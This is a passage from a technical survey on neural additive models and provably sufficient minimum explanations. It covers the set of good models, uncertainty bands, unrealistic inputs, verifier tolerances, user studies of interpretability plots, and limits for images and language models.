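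In regions with few cases, even a large jump may mean nothing. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, examined a deep dip near 330 in the intensive-care curve for oxygen transfer. They sampled 10,000 models with nearly the best possible loss. The curve jumped down at that point in 7,012 of them and jumped up in some of the others. Only about one patient in 8,000 falls in that part of the range, so the size and direction of the jump barely affect the loss. The drop at 332, which Agarwal and colleagues traced to missing values filled in with the average, is based on far more patients. The dip and the drop are probably separate, although they are almost side by side on the plot.

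Regions with little data matter more for exact explanations than for accuracy. A dip in the curve that affects one patient in 8,000 barely changes the model's error, but a worst-case drop is calculated from the curve's lowest point, however few cases lie there. Noise where data is sparse can therefore put a feature into a minimum explanation, even though the proof is valid.

### Ensembles and uncertainty bands

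The simplest safeguard is to train an ensemble, as Agarwal and colleagues did with 20 NAMs, and compare the curves. Disagreement is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because similar training runs tend to find similar models. When Zhong and colleagues fitted additive models to many random subsets of the data, the results were often too alike to represent the full range of good models.

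An averaged model's explanations may differ from those of its members. The average of models A and B uses 3.5x₁ and −2.5x₂. For the applicant at (1, 1), its minimum explanation contains both salary figures, although A's contains neither. A developer could run the two-stage algorithm on each member and report how often each feature appears in the explanations. This would multiply the computing time by the number of members but show whether an explanation depends on one training run.

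Bayesian NAMs attach an uncertainty band to each curve. In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023), Bouchiat and colleagues start by assuming that every weight is probably close to zero, and they set the strength of this assumption separately for each feature. After training, they estimate the bands with the Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights. If changing the weights hardly affects the loss, the band is wide. The method also adjusts each assumption's strength to the data, so it can shrink the effects of unnecessary features to almost nothing.

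To keep the calculation manageable, the method treats each feature's network as a separate block, which can hide the ambiguity that concurvity causes. An example is the two identical salary figures, with straight-line curves, 1,000 past cases and a numerical outcome. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the initial assumption also gives each slope a standard deviation of 1, the full calculation leaves each slope with a standard deviation of 0.71, because one slope can rise as the other falls. Treating the slopes as separate blocks gives 0.03. The resulting band would be misleadingly narrow, because the data can't determine how to divide the effect between the two figures.

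*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models (2026)*, which models effects that build up over time, combines both approaches. It applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer of each network in an ensemble, averages the resulting variances and adds the variance between members:

total variance = average variance within members + variance between members

The second term can reveal disagreement that each member's own band misses, but only if the training runs differ enough to disagree.

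### Exploring the whole set of good models

A more ambitious reply is to describe every model that fits almost as well as the best one. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Zhong and colleagues calculate an approximation of it for additive models made of flat steps. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, the training loss is convex in their heights, and the models within, say, 1% of the lowest loss form a single region without gaps. The researchers fit the largest ellipsoid they can inside it:

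(w − c)ᵀ Q (w − c) ≤ 1

Here w lists the step heights, c is the model at the centre, and the matrix Q sets how far w can move in each direction. The ellipsoid is long in directions that the data constrain only weakly. A program can search it for a feature's lowest and highest importance among the good models. In data on diabetes, glucose was the most important feature throughout the set, and its importance was large even in the model where it was lowest.

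These ranges need careful reading when features overlap. In the salary example, x₁ has a lowest importance of zero because the model can use x₂ instead, and vice versa. A reader who concluded that both were unnecessary and dropped them would remove all the information about salary.

No comparable method gives the full set of good models for NAMs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning (2026)* explains that calculating this set exactly for a neural network is generally intractable, so researchers can study only the good models their training runs happen to reach. The paper distinguishes disagreement over predictions from disagreement over which features a model relies on. Models A and B make the same predictions on the bank's data but differ greatly in which features they rely on.

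*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma (2025)* argues that when many models fit about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. Noise in the outcome makes this more common because it makes simple and complicated models harder to tell apart. On this view, users should choose a model that also agrees with what they know about the subject. This is a good argument for using simple models, but someone must still choose among simple models that disagree.

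### Finding and editing flaws

Defenders of additive models can reasonably reply that people noticed the asthma term and the filled-in oxygen values because they could read the curves. The same errors would have been much harder to find in an ordinary network. But a curve shows only the effect the model assigns to that feature. The sparse COMPAS model's curve for race was nearly flat, so inspecting it would not have revealed any racial difference carried by other features.

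Fixing a flaw is also less simple than deleting a curve. A reviewer of model B would probably object that higher payslip salaries lower the score. Deleting the payslip curve leaves 6x₁, which makes every past applicant's score six times too large because the downward curve no longer offsets the upward one. Deleting f₂ from model A changes nothing.

Zhong and colleagues address this by moving a user's edited model to the nearest point in the set of good models. In the diabetes data, the curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. When they removed the jump, the edited model fell outside the set, so the program returned the closest model in the set, which kept a small jump. This took about two milliseconds. An editing tool without this step, such as GAMChanger, lets users draw any curve but cannot guarantee that the edited model still predicts well. For a NAM, the developer would have to retrain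 after the edit. If the bank removed the payslip figure and retrained, the best fit would be f₁ = x₁.

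## What the guarantee covers and what people make of it

For the applicant in the five-feature loan example, the minimum explanation was age and income. This guarantees that the trained model approves every application with an age of 41 and an income of 52,000 whose other features stay within the agreed range, and that no single feature would guarantee approval. It does not cover another 41-year-old with the same income but debts too large for that range, or a retrained model, whose curves may differ. It also isn't evidence that approving her was a good decision.

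A sufficient explanation lists features that keep the outcome in place. A reader can easily mistake it for a list of what could change the outcome, but changing age alone cannot reverse the approval, even though age is in the explanation. A rejected applicant can learn from a sufficient explanation which features keep her rejected, but not which changes would get her approved.

### The range decides the answer

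A set that is sufficient for a wide range is also sufficient for a narrower one, so widening the range can only lengthen the minimum explanation or leave its size unchanged. In the experiments of Bassan and colleagues, for example, the average size on FICO HELOC doubled between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The features in the explanation can change too. Suppose another applicant has a score of 3.0 and three features:

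| Feature | Drop, narrow range | Drop, wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Income | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Credit history | 1.4 | 4.0 |

In the narrow range, fixing age leaves a total drop of 2.8, which is within the budget. No other single feature is enough, so age is the whole explanation. In the wide range, the only minimum explanation is income and credit history. Age is no longer included because its curve has a dip near the applicant's age and falls no further, while the other two curves keep falling.

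The two answers are equally correct. A bank worried about errors in its records could set each range to the size of a typical error. If it wanted to know whether a decision would stay the same through a year of ordinary changes in someone's finances, it would need wider ranges. Either way, the explanation means little unless the bank states the ranges with it.

### Inputs that never occur

Because each feature varies independently, the region can contain combinations that no real person has. In US census data, everyone recorded as a husband is also recorded as married, but a verifier may still find a counterexample with an unmarried husband. The explanation then has to include marital status to rule out a case that cannot arise.

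An obvious remedy is to train a second model, a detector, to recognise realistic inputs, and to require the prediction to hold only for inputs the detector accepts. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, worked out what this does to the difficulty of finding explanations when every feature is yes-or-no and the detector is a neural network:

| Question | Linear model | Linear model with detector | Decision tree | Decision tree with detector |
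|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | Easy | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| What is the smallest change? | Easy | NP-complete | Easy | NP-complete |
| How many combinations change the prediction? | #P-complete | #P-complete | Easy | #P-complete |

The proof uses a classifier that gives one class to the input being explained and the other class to everything else. Whether a set is sufficient then depends only on which inputs the detector accepts, so explaining this classifier is as hard as explaining the detector. Amir and colleagues did not study NAMs, but a small network can reproduce a straight line, so every linear model is also a NAM and the results for linear models apply to NAMs too. With a neural detector, a NAM therefore loses its worst-case advantage over an ordinary network in finding the smallest sufficient set.

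Amir and colleagues show that even a detector as simple as a linear model makes it NP-complete to find the smallest input change that alters another linear model's prediction. One model can require a weighted total to be at least some number while the other requires it to be at most that number. The search must then find inputs whose total equals that number exactly, which is again the subset sum problem.

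The detector also makes errors, because learning which inputs are realistic is often harder than the original prediction task. If it wrongly rejects a realistic applicant, the guarantee doesn't cover her.

Explicit rules are a more modest alternative. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted if-then rules from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and ignored any input that breaks one. They tested this on decision lists (rules tried in order until one applies), boosted trees and binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations without and with the rules.

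| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

The rules also made sufficient explanations faster to compute for all three kinds of model, but the smallest changes became larger. For the decision list on the income data, their average size rose from 1.00 to 1.60 features, because some changes that had seemed to need only one feature were impossible unless another feature changed too.

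These shorter explanations hold only for people whose data satisfy the rules. Every rule fits all the training data, and the average rule was right for about 99% of held-out cases. But the program extracted around 2,000 rules per dataset. If each failed for 1% of new cases, about 20 would fail for an average new case. Most of those rules would not affect a given explanation, and the program can list the ones it relied on so that someone can check them.

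Rules can also produce explanations that are correct but strange. Yu and colleagues give an example that also works for an additive model, recast here as a loan decision. The model gives one point each for a home, a job and a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least two points. An applicant has a home and a job but no guarantor. Suppose that everyone without a guarantor has both a home and a job. "No guarantor" is then a minimum explanation for her approval, even though having a guarantor would have raised her score. Her home or her job would also be enough by itself, and most readers would surely find either more helpful.

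Sorting would have missed all three one-feature explanations, because it does not use the rule and so fixes both the home and the job. Greedy deletion still works with rules, since fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. A developer could run the two-stage algorithm on the full box, then try deleting features from the result while the verifier enforces the rules. The final set would be sufficient and no larger than the two-stage result, but it might not be the smallest possible. Yu and colleagues did not test their method on NAMs.

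### Several minimum explanations

The five-feature loan applicant has two minimum explanations, age with income and age with credit history. With larger models there can be far more. If ten features have equal drops and the budget requires fixing five of them, there are 252. A lender that reports only one could choose the one that looks best, for example one that leaves out a sensitive feature tied with a harmless one.

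For a two-class NAM with known drops, a few additions are enough to find out where each feature stands. Let k be the size of a minimum explanation. The exchange argument gives two tests:

- A feature is in every minimum explanation if the k largest drops among the other features do not make a sufficient set.
- A feature is in at least one if it makes a sufficient set together with the k − 1 largest drops among the others.

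For the applicant, k is 2. The best pair without age is income and credit history, which leaves a total drop of 3.5. This exceeds the budget of 3.0, so every minimum explanation includes age. The two minimum explanations are age with income and age with credit history. Fixing age and debt leaves a drop of 3.9, which is over the budget, and fixing age and recent applications also leaves too large a drop. The bank could give the reason as "age, together with either income or credit history", which is more informative than either pair alone.

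Other models require a search. Yu and colleagues listed the 20 smallest explanations for each case instead of relying on one. In their critique of additive models, Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend giving domain experts a collection of equally good models, because experts may be able to judge which features make sense.

### Tolerances and time limits

Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a complete verifier, and that such verifiers often have numerical tolerances and time limits. A timeout may leave unnecessary features in an explanation, but a numerical error is more serious because it could lead the verifier to accept an insufficient set of features.

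A simple precaution is to require the lowest score to be slightly above the boundary, for instance at least 0.01 instead of 0. For the loan applicant, age and income would still pass, but age and credit history, which leave no margin, would not. The margin should be larger than any plausible rounding error, and the bank should mention it because it can change which explanations count as minimum.

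### Do readable models need computed explanations?

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) call a model comprehensible if a person can look at it and find a set of features that is sufficient for a prediction and contains nothing unnecessary. They argue that even decision trees and decision lists, which almost everyone regards as interpretable, fail this test. They therefore disagree with the many advocates of interpretable models who would question the need for exact explanations because people can read the model itself.

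One example is a small decision tree for tic-tac-toe. For one input, the tree checks five features before it reaches a prediction, so a reader who follows the path would report all five. But the prediction stays the same for all eight combinations of values of three of those features, so the other two are enough to determine it. This redundancy can grow without limit, since some trees have a path that checks every feature even though one feature alone determines the prediction.

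Decision lists are harder still. In another example, the rule that applies to an input requires features 2, 4 and 6 to be on. These three features don't guarantee the prediction, although a reader would naturally give them as the reason. If features 1 and 3 were also on, an earlier rule would apply and reverse the prediction. A correct answer is that features 4 and 6 are on and feature 3 is off. Feature 2 is unnecessary because a later rule gives the same prediction without it. Deciding whether any change to the input would alter a decision list's prediction is NP-complete.

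Their paper doesn't discuss additive models, but its argument partly applies to them. Someone who has the drops for five features can find a minimum explanation in a minute with a pencil, which is easier than the decision-list example. Getting the drops is harder. A reader of a NAM with 23 features would have to find the lowest point of each curve within the allowed range, without missing a narrow dip, and then sort and add the drops. Few people would do this, and a printed plot may not be accurate enough. Even sampling 1,000 points per query, as described earlier, mostly gave explanations that the verifier could not confirm.

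Rudin thinks the model should be its own explanation. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Models and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Rudin regards interpretability as specific to each domain, so no single definition fits every purpose. On this view, many users do not need their models to pass the test set by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev. A doctor reviewing the pneumonia model wants to know whether the risk curves make medical sense. The asthma error was visible because the curve showed asthma lowering the risk. A minimum explanation might have included asthma for some patients, but it would not have shown the direction of the effect.

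Rudin's objection is also mainly to explanations that approximate black-box models and can misdescribe them. A verified explanation of a NAM is exact. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still recommend interpretable models, because exact explanations of them are usually quick to compute in practice. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Plots are better for reviewing a model before use, and only a computed explanation can guarantee that an individual decision holds over a range of inputs.

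### How data scientists read the plots

The case for plots assumes that people read them well. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this with data scientists. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a version of the US census income data. Eleven other participants explored the data and a trained model in a computer notebook. Six used InterpretML's additive model, and five used SHAP with an ordinary boosted-tree model. Everyone received a short tutorial, and the questions directed them to the affected features.

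| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994 and may be out of date | 10 of 11 |
| A few misclassified cases are a poor guide to improving a model | 8 of 11 |
| Some missing ages had been replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours had been divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
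| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

The missing ages matter most here. Kaur and colleagues had replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. The filled-in oxygen values in the intensive-care data caused a similar artifact. Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with the ages, although a question asked specifically about age and income. Eight missed the duplicated education feature, a simple case of concurvity.

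With 11 people, the true rate for noticing the missing ages could be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. The counts also combine the two tools, and participants did better with one than the other, so the counts do not measure how well people read additive models in particular.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available and produced plots. Participants also leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less. Rich Caruana, who helped to develop the additive model in the study, was one of the researchers, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

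These results weaken the claim that plots are enough, but they do not show that proofs would help. If people trust a tool because it produces plots, they may trust one even more when its output includes the word "provably". A verified explanation of the census model would have been correct for that model but could still have been useless, because the ages in the training data were wrong.

### Whether shorter explanations help

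Researchers who compute minimum explanations generally assume that shorter is better. Bassan and colleagues cite a "prevailing consensus" that smaller sets are more informative. Their experiments measure size, time and sufficiency but involve no users. Yu and colleagues describe their shorter explanations as "presumably easier to interpret by humans". Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say one would expect an average person to relate better to a rule with two conditions than to one with five.

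Some indirect evidence supports them. Kaur and colleagues summarise two experiments. In one, by Lage and colleagues, longer explanations overloaded people's cognitive abilities. In the other, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people found it easier to predict what a model would do when it had few features. But having fewer features did not change how willing they were to follow the model, and showing them too much of its workings could also lead them to follow it when it was wrong.

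Neither experiment compared a minimum explanation with a longer sufficient one. Researchers could easily test this by giving one group the four-feature explanations that the two-stage algorithm found for the breast cancer model and another group the 16-feature sets from greedy deletion. They could then ask both groups which changes to a case might alter the prediction. The shorter explanation might well do worse on some questions, for example because people might assume that a feature outside it has no effect, when changing that feature can move the score a long way without pushing it across the decision boundary.

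### Images, text and language models

A NAM is readable only if each input means something by itself, as age and income do. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a person can learn almost nothing from a single pixel about why a model classified an image as it did, and that pixel values can vary without visibly changing the picture. A minimum explanation made of scattered pixels would be provably sufficient but would not help a person understand the classification.

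An additive model of pixels would also be a poor classifier. Two pixels form an edge when either one is bright and the other is dark, and a NAM cannot represent this pattern, in which exactly one of two conditions holds. An additive model of text has the same problem, because the effect of "not" depends on the word that follows. "Good" and "not bad" are favourable, while "bad" and "not good" are unfavourable.

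Larger units help somewhat. A developer could divide an image into non-overlapping squares, give each square its own network and add up the outputs. Sorting would then find the fewest squares that guarantee the prediction, because the squares share no pixels and their drops still add up. But each verification query would involve every pixel in a square instead of one number, and the model could not capture interactions between squares. If the squares overlapped, chains of shared pixels would join the whole image into one group, which the method for interacting features could not handle.

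Guaranteed explanations are even harder to obtain for large language models. These models read text as a long sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and their layers repeatedly combine information from different tokens, so the score is not a sum of one term per token and sorting does not apply. Bassan and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind these models, are still a significant challenge for verifiers. The perturbation region is also hard to define, since a word has no natural range of nearby values. If a free token could become any other token, most of the resulting texts would be nonsense, and the explanation might have to include nearly every word to rule them out.

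One way to use a NAM with such data is to put it after another network. In a concept bottleneck model, one network estimates properties that people can name, such as whether a bird has a red wing, and a second model predicts the class from those estimates. If the second model is a NAM, the two-stage algorithm can find a minimum explanation in terms of the named properties. But the proof would take the first network's estimates as given. If that network detected a red wing where there was only a shadow, the explanation would still include the red wing, and the verifier would confirm it.
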